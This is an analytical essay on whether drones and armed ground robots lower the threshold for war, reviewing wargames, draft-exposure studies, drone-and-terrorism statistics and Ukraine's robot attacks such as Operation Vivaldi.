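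Alnajar also points out that the book concedes drones shrink the bargaining range, yet leaves this out of its caveats when it suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports. With a smaller bargaining range, a state could react calmly to every lost drone and still be more likely to end up at war over the dispute itself. The book's systematic case studies also end in May 2022, before Russia began bombarding Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. Those attacks differ greatly from the loss of a single reconnaissance aircraft because the drones are meant to reach and destroy their targets.

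Lin-Greenberg's claims are narrower than some of this criticism implies. He writes that drones do not prevent war, calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic", and sees the revolutionary effect of drones mainly in crises below the threshold of war.

In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener accepts the book's account of leaders' incentives and asks how democracies should respond. He argues that if soldiers' deaths no longer restrain a government, the legislature has to restore some of that restraint. He proposes, among other things, that a named person be responsible for every lethal action and that authority for semi-autonomous weapons expire unless Congress renews it every two years. These rules would apply to the decision to use force, where the book finds that drones loosen restraint most, and would leave the milder reaction to losing a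 drone unchanged.

### How the other side reads a drone

Restraint after a loss prevents escalation only if the two governments understand each other's moves in roughly the same way. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) explored this in a one-day exercise in Geneva on November 20, 2018, with diplomats and military advisers who worked on arms control. *Tabletop Exercise on Armed UAVs* (Herby, 2018) describes four teams, each playing a state, that faced each other in pairs. Unlike Lin-Greenberg's teams, these teams played against live opponents, and a control group passed each side's moves to the other.

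In the first scenario, a dispute over an island, only one team deployed an armed drone, which it used for surveillance. It chose a drone because it reasoned that losing a crew could create pressure at home to escalate. Other teams held their drones back because they thought a drone would be too weak a signal of their commitment to their claim, or that the other side might shoot it down and start an escalation. They preferred crewed aircraft, satellites or jamming.

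In the second scenario, neighboring states took sides in a civil war. Three of the four teams used armed drones, as did the government fighting the war. They valued the anonymity, expected less pressure to respond if they lost a drone, and thought drones made a proxy war easier to conduct. The fourth team instead openly sent military advisers as a tripwire force.

Herby concludes that restraint may be more common in disputes between states and that drones may be more attractive in civil wars. The exercise only weakly supports the claim about restraint, because the organizers told every team in the island scenario to avoid direct armed conflict. Its more useful result is that one side could treat an attack on a drone as a minor loss of equipment while the other saw it as grounds for an aggressive response. A government that wanted a fight could also use the more serious interpretation as a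 pretext.

Woodhams and Borrie, in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, describe a similar inconsistency within one country. In a CSIS study, American military policymakers regarded the loss of their own drone as different in kind from the loss of a crewed aircraft. They were much less sure that they would treat an enemy drone entering their airspace differently from a crewed aircraft. If other governments think the same way, a government that sends a drone will tend to underestimate how provocative that is. Lin-Greenberg's main games could not have revealed this problem because their players responded only to the loss of an American aircraft.

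### When robots kill soldiers

When a ground robot blows up a trench with soldiers in it, remote-controlled restraint predicts a calm response only from the robot's owner. The side whose soldiers died is in the same position as the three teams that lost a crew, all of which proposed military strikes. An officer on one of those teams wanted to send the message that "you attack our people, we at least respond in kind".

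*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020, describes a RAND wargame that included the loss of both crews and uncrewed machines. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making organization, China tried to blockade Japan, at first with a single destroyer on the advice of its AI. The move baffled the American side and failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

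Up to this point nobody had died. Japan and the United States then decided that China's behavior was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

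The sharpest jump in violence followed the first deaths, which fits Lin-Greenberg's reasoning. But those deaths followed earlier attacks on machines, which China may have seen as low-risk because they killed nobody. Together, the attacks provoked Japan and the United States into abandoning their restraint over lost machines, and because China had people within reach, the response killed a crew. RAND did not run a matching game with crewed ships and aircraft in place of the machines, so we can't know whether that version would have escalated sooner.

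RAND's researchers considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines occupy the battlefield, because people can stop to think and lost machines create little pressure to retaliate. They considered it most dangerous for machines to make the decisions while people are exposed to attack. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. A drawback of the safer arrangement was that Japan and the United States mostly reacted to China's moves.

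An army whose infantry faces robots can keep people in charge of its decisions, but it cannot choose the safer arrangement because its soldiers are still on the battlefield.

RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, in line with theories about machines that react faster than people. The sinking of the submarine, however, was deliberate and followed repeated provocations. Players sometimes switched systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The researchers thought crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, though allies might not see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment to defend them.

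Lin-Greenberg's teams could choose a limited response because a missile site had shot down the aircraft, and destroying that site would both weaken Katunia and answer the attack. An army that has lost soldiers to a few cheap robots has no such target. The instrumental reasoning that led the teams to strike one launcher could therefore lead that army to attack people far behind the front, as Gartzke predicted.

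The argument about honor in *The Remote Revolution* suggests the opposite. If an attack by a machine is less insulting than an attack by soldiers, the victim's government might retaliate less for the same number of deaths. None of Lin-Greenberg's seven teams lost people to a machine, so his main games do not test this. To test it, researchers could tell some teams that robots killed four border guards and tell others that soldiers did, keeping everything else the same.

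Two other games included robotic forces, but neither was designed to compare a government's reaction to losing a machine with its reaction to losing soldiers. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in a battle between companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council described Aquatic Tiger, a two-day game about a conflict over Taiwan in which the American side had long-range underwater drones. The game was meant to explore what such drones could do, and its players included former military and intelligence officials.

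The prediction of anger and retaliation is strongest for an attack that breaks a peace. If a robot kills soldiers at a quiet border, their government faces much the same choice as the teams that lost a crew. In a war like the one in Ukraine, soldiers die every day and both armies are already attacking each other with most of what they have. Losing another trench to a robot gives the defenders one more reason to fight, but their government does not face a separate decision about whether to go to war.

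## Statistics on leaders' exposure to war and on states with remote weapons

Researchers cannot assign robotic forces to governments at random, but two studies used cases in which chance decided how dangerous a war was for particular people or their children. They give good evidence that people who risk less support war more. The evidence that states with remote weapons start more conflicts is much weaker, because the states that buy these weapons often have enemies already.

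### Legislators with sons of draft age

The US Congress voted repeatedly on conscription during the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares the votes of legislators with draft-age sons to those of legislators with daughters of the same age, who could not be drafted. Because a child's sex is a matter of chance, the two groups should otherwise have voted alike.

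The researchers collected 248 votes from 1917 to 1974. They used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favored the draft, and set aside 108 as too ambiguous. They found the legislators' children in census records, obituaries and official biographies. Their main comparison covers 103 votes and 1,427 legislators with at least one child of draft age. On average, legislators supported the draft in 58 percent of votes.

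| Comparison | Difference in support for the draft |
|---|---|
| Draft-age son, compared with draft-age daughter | 7 to 11 points lower |
| Same comparison, following legislators as their children entered or left the age range | 6 to 11 points lower |
| Only son just young enough to draft, compared with just too old | 19 points lower |
| Only daughter just below the age limit, compared with just above | No clear difference |

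For comparison, belonging to the president's party was associated with an 11-point rise in support. The effect of having a son at risk may be larger than the estimate in the first row, because legislators with daughters could have sons-in-law of draft age. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had only a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle, though he also risked injury and losing years of work.

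A year after their youngest son passed the age limit, legislators were on average 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to support the draft than a year before he reached it. This suggests self-interest. If legislators with sons at risk had learned more about what the draft did to families and changed their minds on principle, they should have kept opposing it after their own sons were safe.

During the First World War, when conscription was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win reelection. They seem to have protected their sons even though it hurt their careers. Machines that replace soldiers could therefore weaken two separate restraints on leaders, fear of how voters will react to casualties and fear for their own families.

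The votes were about conscription, however, and a legislator could support a war while trying to keep a son out of it. Legislators with draft-age sons were no less hawkish on measures unrelated to the draft, but those measures covered all other congressional business, so this result is weak evidence about whether the same legislators would have voted against going to war.

McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had faced the same exposure, 30 of the 88 votes that favored conscription would have gone the other way. Those 30 include a failed Senate attempt in 1970 to effectively end the draft and a failed attempt in 1971 to withdraw from southeast Asia. Robots would have the opposite effect, by removing existing exposure. Only about a quarter of the legislators had a draft-age son at any given vote. If those legislators had stopped worrying about their sons, support across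 Congress would have risen by about 2 to 3 percentage points (0.26 × 7 to 0.26 × 11), which could change only a close vote.

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, so robots there would mostly replace volunteers, and few legislators have children at risk. In countries that still conscript, robots could do more to weaken legislators' reluctance to start wars in which their own children might fight.

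Members of Congress also share responsibility for war with a president. Kings decided more directly, and McGuirk and colleagues cite research by Benzell and Cooke showing that family ties between European monarchs helped make war less frequent. That fits the theory that leaders fight more readily when they personally lose less from war, though a monarch with relatives on the other throne had more to lose than soldiers' lives.

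### The Vietnam draft lottery

In 1969 the US government drew birth dates in a lottery to decide the order in which it would call young men to fight in Vietnam. It called men with low numbers first and never reached those with high numbers. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) used a sample of 260 people from a survey that interviewed members of the high school class of 1965 before the lottery and again in 1973.

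Men with low lottery numbers became more opposed to the war and more liberal than men with high numbers, and voted more for Democrats. They were also more likely to leave the party they had supported as teenagers. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced on the political science site Good Authority, the lottery number usually had a larger effect on later attitudes than teenage party loyalty did. The effect came from the prospect of being sent to the war rather than from military service.

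The effect appeared only among men who had been heading for college. This may be because student deferments had protected them until about the time of the lottery, so a low number put them at new personal risk. Their differences over the Vietnam War lasted into the 1990s, but their more general opposition to the use of force weakened with age. The sample is small, though, and the war was already unpopular when the men were surveyed again in 1973.

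Both natural experiments found clearer effects than the survey experiments on drones, possibly because the risks were more personal. A low lottery number endangered the man who drew it, and the draft threatened legislators' own sons, while survey respondents read about danger to soldiers they did not know. In a country with a volunteer army, robots mostly spare people whom voters and leaders do not know, so the survey experiments may be the better guide there. The lottery and the congressional votes are closer to the situation in a country that drafts widely.

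### Why owners of remote weapons fight more

Cruise missiles let a state strike without risking a crew, and several states had them long before armed drones spread. One dissertation found that states with cruise missiles initiated armed force at about twice the rate of other states. This is consistent with safer weapons lowering the threshold for using force, but the same ratio can appear when the weapons have no effect.

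Suppose there are 100 states. Twenty have a hostile neighbor and each use force in 20 percent of years, while the other 80 each use it in 5 percent. Half of the threatened states buy a remote weapon, and so do a tenth of the others. The weapon doesn't change any state's behavior.

| | Threatened states | Other states | Average rate of using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the weapon | 10 | 8 | 13.3% |
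| Without it | 10 | 72 | 6.8% |

States with remote weapons use force about twice as often as states without them because more of them already had a hostile neighbor. Statisticians call this selection. Researchers can adjust for it by comparing states with similar wealth, military strength or type of government, but no dataset records how strongly a government privately expects a war.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examines which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. States were more likely to pursue them if they faced security threats such as terrorism or wanted more international status. Leaders who care about status may also be quicker to take offense. Type of government made no significant difference through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get armed drones because China had begun to export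 them. This further weakens the link that Sauer and Schörnig drew between drones and democracy.

China's entry into the market could also help with the selection problem, because it made drones easier to buy for reasons that had little to do with any particular buyer's disputes. A researcher could check whether non-democracies started more disputes after 2011 than before, compared with democracies over the same years. But the Arab uprisings began at about the same time and drew several non-democratic governments into wars, so the comparison would need to account for that. There seems to be no peer-reviewed cross-national study of whether armed drones lead their owners to start more disputes.

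### Small states with combat drones

The closest study is a master's thesis at Duke University, *The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), which examined pairs of states from 2000 to 2020 in which at least one state had a small military. Drones could plausibly make small states harder to attack, so that they faced fewer crises, or make them bold enough to start more.

Hung found no statistically significant link between drone ownership and crises. In pairs where neither state had drones, the chance of a crisis in a given year was about 3.8 percent. After adjustment for wealth, military capability, type of government and alliances, each additional drone owner in the pair was associated with a rise of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Doubling the crisis rate would take a rise of 3.8 points, which is within that range, so the adjusted result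 cannot rule out an effect as large as the one in the cruise missile study. The unadjusted comparison has a smaller margin of error and seems to exclude a doubling, but it does not correct for selection.

Hung suggests that the two effects may both be real and cancel each other out. Two case studies in the thesis illustrate this. Azerbaijan used drones to go on the offensive against Armenia in 2020, and Ukraine used them to hold off a much stronger invader.

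The thesis's measure of drone ownership is a bigger problem. Because few governments announce when they acquire armed drones, Hung counts a state as an owner from the first time it used one in combat. A state whose drones deterred every attacker would never have used them and would count as having none, which makes deterrence hard to detect. The sample also leaves out pairs of states that stayed at peace throughout, because it comes from a database of international crises.

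The definition of a crisis is also broad, since one can begin with a threat, a trade embargo or a troop movement, and the thesis does not separate the side that started it from the side that responded. The threshold for using force could therefore fall without changing Hung's figures, if drone owners had the same number of crises but fired sooner in each.

In a second test, states that owned drones had fewer formal alliances, which Hung interprets as a sign that drones let small states defend themselves. The alliance data end in 2012, before most small states had armed drones, so this result is based on very few owners.

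### Less terrorism for the owner

*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) is the largest peer-reviewed study of what happens to countries after they get armed drones. It examines terrorism in all 18 countries that acquired them between 2001 and 2019. *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?* (Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a newspaper account of the research, gives the main result as about six fewer terrorist attacks (a 35 percent drop) and 31 fewer deaths (a 75 percent drop) per country each year. These figures imply a starting point of about 17 attacks and 41 deaths per country each year.

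The study uses two-way fixed effects to compare each country with itself before and after it got drones. This controls for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and for trends that affect all countries in the same year. It also adjusts for civil war, income, type of government, American counterterrorism aid and terrorism in neighboring countries.

These steps deal with part of the selection problem. A country with a permanently hostile neighbor no longer distorts the result, because it had that neighbor before the purchase too. The timing of the purchase can still mislead. If governments buy drones when terrorism is at its worst, attacks may fall afterward because an unusually bad period has ended. A government that buys drones in an emergency probably also hires more police and sends more soldiers, and the estimated effect of drones then includes the effects of those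 measures. Schwartz and Fuhrmann note that the figures vary with choices in the analysis, and they are more confident that drones reduce terrorism than they are about the size of the reduction.

Only 11 of the 18 countries in the study carried out a drone strike on any target in those years. The other seven acquired weapons that could kill at no risk to a crew but did not use them, which counts against any claim that owning such weapons is enough to make a state use force. However, if drones do cut terrorism by a third, governments have a security reason to use them more often, apart from the safety of their own soldiers.

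### More terrorism in Pakistan

Studies of the American campaign in Pakistan mostly find the opposite. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes that killed militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. They argue that drones made the militants' rural bases dangerous, so the militants moved to cities. There they did not know the area and the government was stronger, so civilians were the easiest targets. Strikes that killed civilians had no detectable effect on terrorism, which counts against the common view that anger over civilian deaths drives the violence.

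This is the best statistical support for Gartzke's earlier prediction that a side facing machines will look for people to attack elsewhere. In Pakistan, most of the people attacked in this way were not citizens of the country that sent the drones.

Selection is a problem here too. *Killing to Multiply?* points out that the United States may strike because it expects a terrorist attack, in which case the strike did not cause the attack that followed. Several researchers have dealt with this by finding a factor that affected the strikes but had no other connection to terrorism.

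Mahmood used wind to estimate how drone strikes affected terrorism in Pakistan. If wind affects whether strikes happen on a given day but does not otherwise affect terrorism, then any difference in later attacks between windy and calm periods must come from the strikes. By this method, drone strikes were responsible for 16 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and 2,964 deaths. Saeed and Spagat used cloud cover and rain in North Waziristan, where most strikes fell, and found that strikes there caused a large increase in suicide attacks across the country.

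Such designs are weaker because bad weather may also keep bombers and their intended victims at home. This is less of a problem in Saeed and Spagat's study, since rain over one remote region should have little direct effect on an attack in a distant city.

*The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020) compares drone strikes that hit a terrorist leader with strikes that aimed at one and missed. American planners had chosen both sets of targets, and whether the missile hit was largely luck. Terrorist groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six months after a strike, ranging from 48 to 70 percent in those months.

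The researchers disagree about the cause. Mahmood finds that strikes raised anti-American feeling and made ordinary Pakistanis more sympathetic to the militants, while Gartzke and Walsh emphasize the militants' move to cities. Rigterink considers whether a leader's death loosens control over subordinates, who may be more eager to attack. The difference matters for robotic ground forces because more careful targeting should help if anger is the main cause, but not if the move to cities is, since militants move to escape effective strikes.

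### Whose safety the studies measure

The findings on 18 countries and on Pakistan mostly cover different victims, which is why they seem to conflict. Schwartz and colleagues measured terrorism inside the countries that owned the drones, while the Pakistan studies measured it inside a country that another state's drones were striking. American drones could have made the United States safer and Pakistani cities more dangerous at the same time, and a study of terrorism in the country that owned the drones would record only the benefit.

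This cannot explain the whole difference. Countries such as Nigeria and Turkey have used drones against groups on or near their own territory, and if those groups had shifted to attacking cities, these countries' terrorism figures should have risen. Perhaps governments with police and soldiers nearby can follow up a strike in ways that the United States could not. The study of 18 countries also compares whole years, while much of the research on Pakistan follows attacks over days, weeks or months, so it could detect a short burst of revenge attacks that yearly totals would hide.

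When both results hold, a government's strikes protect its own citizens and endanger another country's, so it has little reason to stop. This is a worse version of the incentive problem that McGuirk and colleagues found in Congress.

### Wars the datasets miss

Most of this research describes a period when few states used armed drones and the United States did most of the killing with them. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023. In 2021, the United States caused only 16 percent of deaths from drone strikes. The data on 18 countries end in 2019 and Hung's data end in 2020, so both miss most of the newer users.

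Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue from recent cases that drones make civil wars more likely to begin and harder to end. They note that Iran and Egypt supplied drones to Sudan's army, while the United Arab Emirates supplied them to the rebels fighting it. China, which was reluctant to send troops to Myanmar, sent drones to the military government. These cases fit the prediction that governments will join conflicts more readily when their own soldiers stay at home. But states armed foreign allies with rifles and missiles long before drones existed, and Schwartz, Chin and Bartos don't estimate how many of these interventions would have happened anyway.

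None of the datasets covers an army of ground robots. Comparing states would require many states that have such robots, preferably including some at peace, but for now the main users are two armies already at war with each other.

The results for aircraft may also understate the effect ground robots could have, since infantry face far more danger than pilots. Past votes on conscription may be the closer comparison, because they helped decide how many men a government could send to the front.

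## Ground robots against infantry in Ukraine, 2024 to 2026

Ukraine has used armed ground robots against infantry more than any other country. Most accounts of these attacks come from the units that carried them out, which are also looking for recruits, money and machines. Nearly all the details of the largest attack so far, by 28 robots in October 2026, come from the Russian side.

### Early attacks without infantry

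On December 20, 2024, a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said the brigade had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. According to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground FPV drones*, he said the attack used dozens of machines, including ground robots with machine guns, but did not say when it took place. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) adds that the attack destroyed Russian positions, but it relies on the same spokesman.

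The Counteroffensive (2025), a newsletter that interviewed officers from the unit, describes the attack as a test of whether several units could coordinate so many ground and aerial machines. Expectations were low at first. Ryan (2026) lists surveillance, mine clearing and machine-gun fire among the ground robots' jobs. In *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, a report from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, the officer who oversaw the attack says, citing intercepted messages, that the Russian soldiers panicked.

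In the summer of 2025, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade used robots to capture a position in the Kharkiv region. The brigade's video, which Deccan Herald describes, shows an aerial drone dropping a bomb to clear a path. One ground robot then drove in and exploded while the others waited nearby. Someone in the trench held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender, and two Russian soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the attack, said that the army had lost soldiers trying to storm the same trench. The army kept the attack secret at first, and President Volodymyr Zelensky publicized it in April 2026.

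By February 2026, the robots were carrying much larger charges. That month, Russian soldiers were using a school in Kupiansk as an ammunition store and had hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. Khartiia sent three ground robots there at night, in a snowstorm. One fired thermobaric rockets, which are most destructive in closed spaces, to drive the soldiers away from the windows. The other two then exploded in or beside the building, one of them with more than 500 pounds (230 kilograms) of explosives. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, said that the building collapsed on at least nine soldiers and that an aerial drone killed another who had crawled out.

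In 24 Kanal's *Без военных на поле боя*, Kopach acknowledges that the attack could easily have failed, because slow ground vehicles are easy targets for FPV drones. He credits planning, the weather and luck for its success. The operators sat tens of kilometers from the front, but soldiers still had to bring the robots to a starting point, and another Ukrainian unit was supposed to occupy the position afterward. Censor.NET's *No soldiers on battlefield* (2026) mentions dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers behind the attack.

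Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* (2026) reports that Russia's defense ministry confirmed that Ukraine used two ground robots with machine guns in offensive operations near Orikhiv, in the Zaporizhzhia region. The article also covers an attack by Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment with robots carrying heavy machine guns. The regiment said that Russian soldiers reported the gunfire by radio without realizing that robots were shooting at them, and that all the robots returned to base.

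In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, compares this with a raid by Ukrainian commandos on the same spit two years earlier. The commandos destroyed equipment before they withdrew. The brigade that sent the robot says only that the robot engaged targets.

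### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near the town of Lyman, began in the spring of 2026 and made the most extensive use of ground robots so far. The Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, kept it secret until September. The operation was meant to eliminate a bulge in the Russian line from which Russian troops could have helped to encircle the cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. When the corps declared the operation over on October 14, it reported that Ukrainian forces had recaptured 277 square kilometers (107 square miles) and 16 villages.

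Outside analysts partly support the gains. Open-source researchers who track the front line also recorded changes in the area, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian military reports regaining 277 km² during Vivaldi*. The article also quotes Christopher Tuck of King's College London, who considers the operation a limited, local success that disrupted one Russian attempt to get around Ukraine's main defensive belt.

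Clearing mines may have been the robots' most useful job. In Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*, the corps says that robots cleared mines from 30 kilometers of routes near the village of Shandryholove. They cleared one very difficult stretch in two nights. The corps estimates that two companies of sappers, soldiers who clear mines by hand, would have needed a week. No sappers were killed or injured. Other robots laid mines along roads that Russian reinforcements might use, with each crew covering up to 200 meters a day.

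The corps attacked Russian positions with robots that each fired two single-shot grenade launchers, then drove into the position and exploded. Against stronger positions it sent old BTR-60 armored personnel carriers packed with explosives and converted to remote control. It also used heavy bomber drones to carry small exploding robots more than 10 kilometers behind Russian lines, so the robots did not have to cross the minefields and the front.

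These air-dropped robots were probably remotely operated rather than autonomous, although UNN's *Ukraine used combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas* (2026) reports that they moved "independently" and searched for targets. Fakti.bg's *More, faster, more deadly!* (2026) reports that operators controlled the corps's grenade-launcher robots from tens of kilometers behind the front. Zinkevych, whose company of attack robots belongs to the same brigade, had also told dev.ua in *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky* that his unit were "partly autonomy haters". They welcomed software that helps with aiming or watching an area, but did not want a robot to drive itself across a battlefield or make its own decisions.

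The robots depended on a lot of other equipment. TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026) credits the corps's electronic warfare units with disrupting more than 20,000 Russian drone missions. According to Ryan, radio beacons kept Ukrainian drones on course when Russia jammed satellite navigation. The corps controlled some of its machines through Starshield, the military version of the American satellite service Starlink. Its commanders acknowledge that the operation would be hard to repeat because so many systems had to work together.

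After the robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, infantry rode forward in armored trucks to take and hold the ground. The defense journalist Axe (*Armored assaults aren't dead*, 2026) thinks the robots have received credit that belongs to these soldiers.

### What the infantry still suffered

Ukrainian infantry needed more than a month to take Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometers. For *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (2026), the Kyiv Independent interviewed soldiers who fought there. The first group of three barely made it across a minefield and then a river whose few bridges had all been destroyed. Two groups behind them set off mines and turned back. In the village, a swarm of FPV drones chased the three soldiers for about four hours. They ran in zigzags to avoid the drones and kept to concrete streets to avoid the mines. All three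 survived, with shrapnel wounds and concussions.

Infantry also did things that the machines could not. Russian soldiers hid in basements, and ruins made it hard to see from the air which houses had basements, so Ukrainian soldiers went in after drone strikes to look for survivors. In the woods, spring leaves hid Russian troops from Ukrainian drones, so the infantry listened for voices and movement. Pairs of soldiers sneaked as far as five kilometers behind Russian positions to cut off supplies and retreat. One battalion commander said that Russian drones spotted these pairs 30 to 40 percent of the time.

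Mines caused 80 percent of the casualties in one battalion that fought for Shandryholove, according to its commander. That figure and the corps's account of how well robots cleared mines in the same sector can both be true. The corps's claim that no one was hurt covers only sappers, not infantry. The corps also says robots removed about 60 percent of the antipersonnel mines in its area, which leaves about 40 percent. The robots cleared routes, while the infantry often moved along tree lines and changed its path to stay unpredictable. Russia could also scatter new mines after the robots had passed.

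The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, told journalists that Russia's overall losses were at least seven times Ukraine's (NV, *Biletskyi details Vivaldi gains, signals more Ukrainian successes may follow*, 2026). A Ukrainian veteran quoted in *Ukraine suffered 10 times fewer casualties than Russia in Vivaldi counteroffensive* (Murdoch, 2026) put the difference at more than tenfold. Both claims come only from the Ukrainian side. The battalion commander who gave the share of casualties caused by mines did not say how many casualties there were.

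Ukraine's losses were substantial even by the corps's own figures. Biletskyi put Russian losses at more than 3,000 by late September, and the corps claimed over 2,000 more in the operation's third phase. If those figures add up to about 5,000, a ratio of 1 to 7 implies about 700 Ukrainian losses before the fourth phase began. Factors other than robots would also help explain a favorable ratio. The Ukrainians took the Russians by surprise and isolated their positions before attacking them. One company commander also said that cold had worn down the Russian soldiers in Shandryholove, some of whom seemed to have died of exposure.

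### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

About two weeks after the corps declared Vivaldi over, a much larger group of robots attacked in the same sector, and Russian drones stopped it. The pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka posted footage by November 1. A Russian military channel then described the force, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) recounts:

- 18 robots with two single-shot grenade launchers each
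- 2 robots with belt-fed automatic grenade launchers
- 8 robots with explosive charges

According to the Russian channel, reconnaissance spotted the robots, and drones destroyed them by diving into them or dropping munitions. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by November 6, so Defence24 treats the number of robots and the outcome as unconfirmed. It also says it is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part. However, in *Роботи замість піхоти* (2026), the Ukrainian version of his report, Axe calls it the largest confirmed ground robot attack of the war. He says the Russian video does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack. He dates the attack to October 30 or slightly earlier, while a Ukrainian site that cites Russian material gives October 28.

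The 28 robots attacked in daylight, whereas a snowstorm and darkness had hidden the three robots at Kupiansk. Russian sources quoted in Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* say that the 28 had no air cover and were exposed to attack drones once the Russians had seen them. During Vivaldi, the corps had jammed Russian drones and sent infantry behind its robots. The failure suggests that more robots cannot make up for a lack of protection against drones, but a single attack known mainly from Russian video is weak evidence.

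Radio links are another obstacle to attacks on this scale. 24 Kanal's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* explains that hills and vegetation block signals to ground robots more than signals to aircraft, even without Russian jamming. The article suggests fiber-optic cables or some AI control as remedies. A robot's camera is also so low that its driver needs a drone overhead to see what lies ahead, so an attack with 28 robots requires a lot of coordination. Armies may therefore give robots more autonomy, even though officers such as Zinkevych dislike it.

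Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine makes enough of these robots to try again soon, perhaps successfully. Ukraine apparently lost no soldiers in the attack, but Russia lost only drones and can repeat its defense just as easily.

### How many missions are attacks

Ukraine's defense ministry counts the missions that units record in DELTA, the army's digital battle-management system. The November 2025 figure below comes from Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026), and the others come from Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026).

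| Month | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| June 2026 | 16,663 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |

By August 20, the total for 2026 had passed 100,000, and by the end of October it was about 171,000.

Deccan Herald reported that in March 2026 Ukraine carried out more than 9,000 missions with robots "equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons". That many attacks would conflict with figures from the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most experienced users of attack robots. According to Bidochko, about 95 percent of the brigade's robot missions are deliveries or evacuations, and 2 percent are combat. In *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*, whose title compares ground robots to a food delivery company, an officer in the brigade's robot battalion told Koval (2026) that engineering and combat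 together make up the remaining 5 percent.

The ministry's own statements resolve most of the discrepancy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) refers to "combat and logistical missions" and gives deliveries and casualty evacuation as examples. The ministry's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) lists the same March total, 9,072, under logistics and evacuation. The newspaper seems to have mistaken a count of all robot missions, or of all unarmed ones, for a count of armed ones.

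If 2 percent of missions across the army were combat missions, the army would have carried out about 180 in March and 630 in October. The true numbers could be lower, because many brigades do not have a company of attack robots. In TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*, Zinkevych estimated that his company had carried out just over 100 strike operations in recent months, which also suggests hundreds of attacks rather than thousands.

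Monthly ground robot missions tripled between November 2025 and March 2026, while the number of units using the robots rose from 67 to 167. Missions per unit rose only from about 44 to 54 a month, so most of the growth came from units that were new to the robots or to the reporting system. The growth is real, but the figures may overstate it. For each verified mission, units earn points that they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to record missions they might previously have left out.

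### How many soldiers robots can replace

In March 2026 Biletskyi predicted that robots could soon take over up to a third of infantry roles at the front, as KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* (2026) and other outlets reported. The 3rd Assault Brigade similarly aims to replace about 30 percent of its infantry. In April, Zelensky ordered at least 50,000 ground robots for the year. By August 20 the ministry had contracted for just over 22,000, nearly twice the total for 2025.

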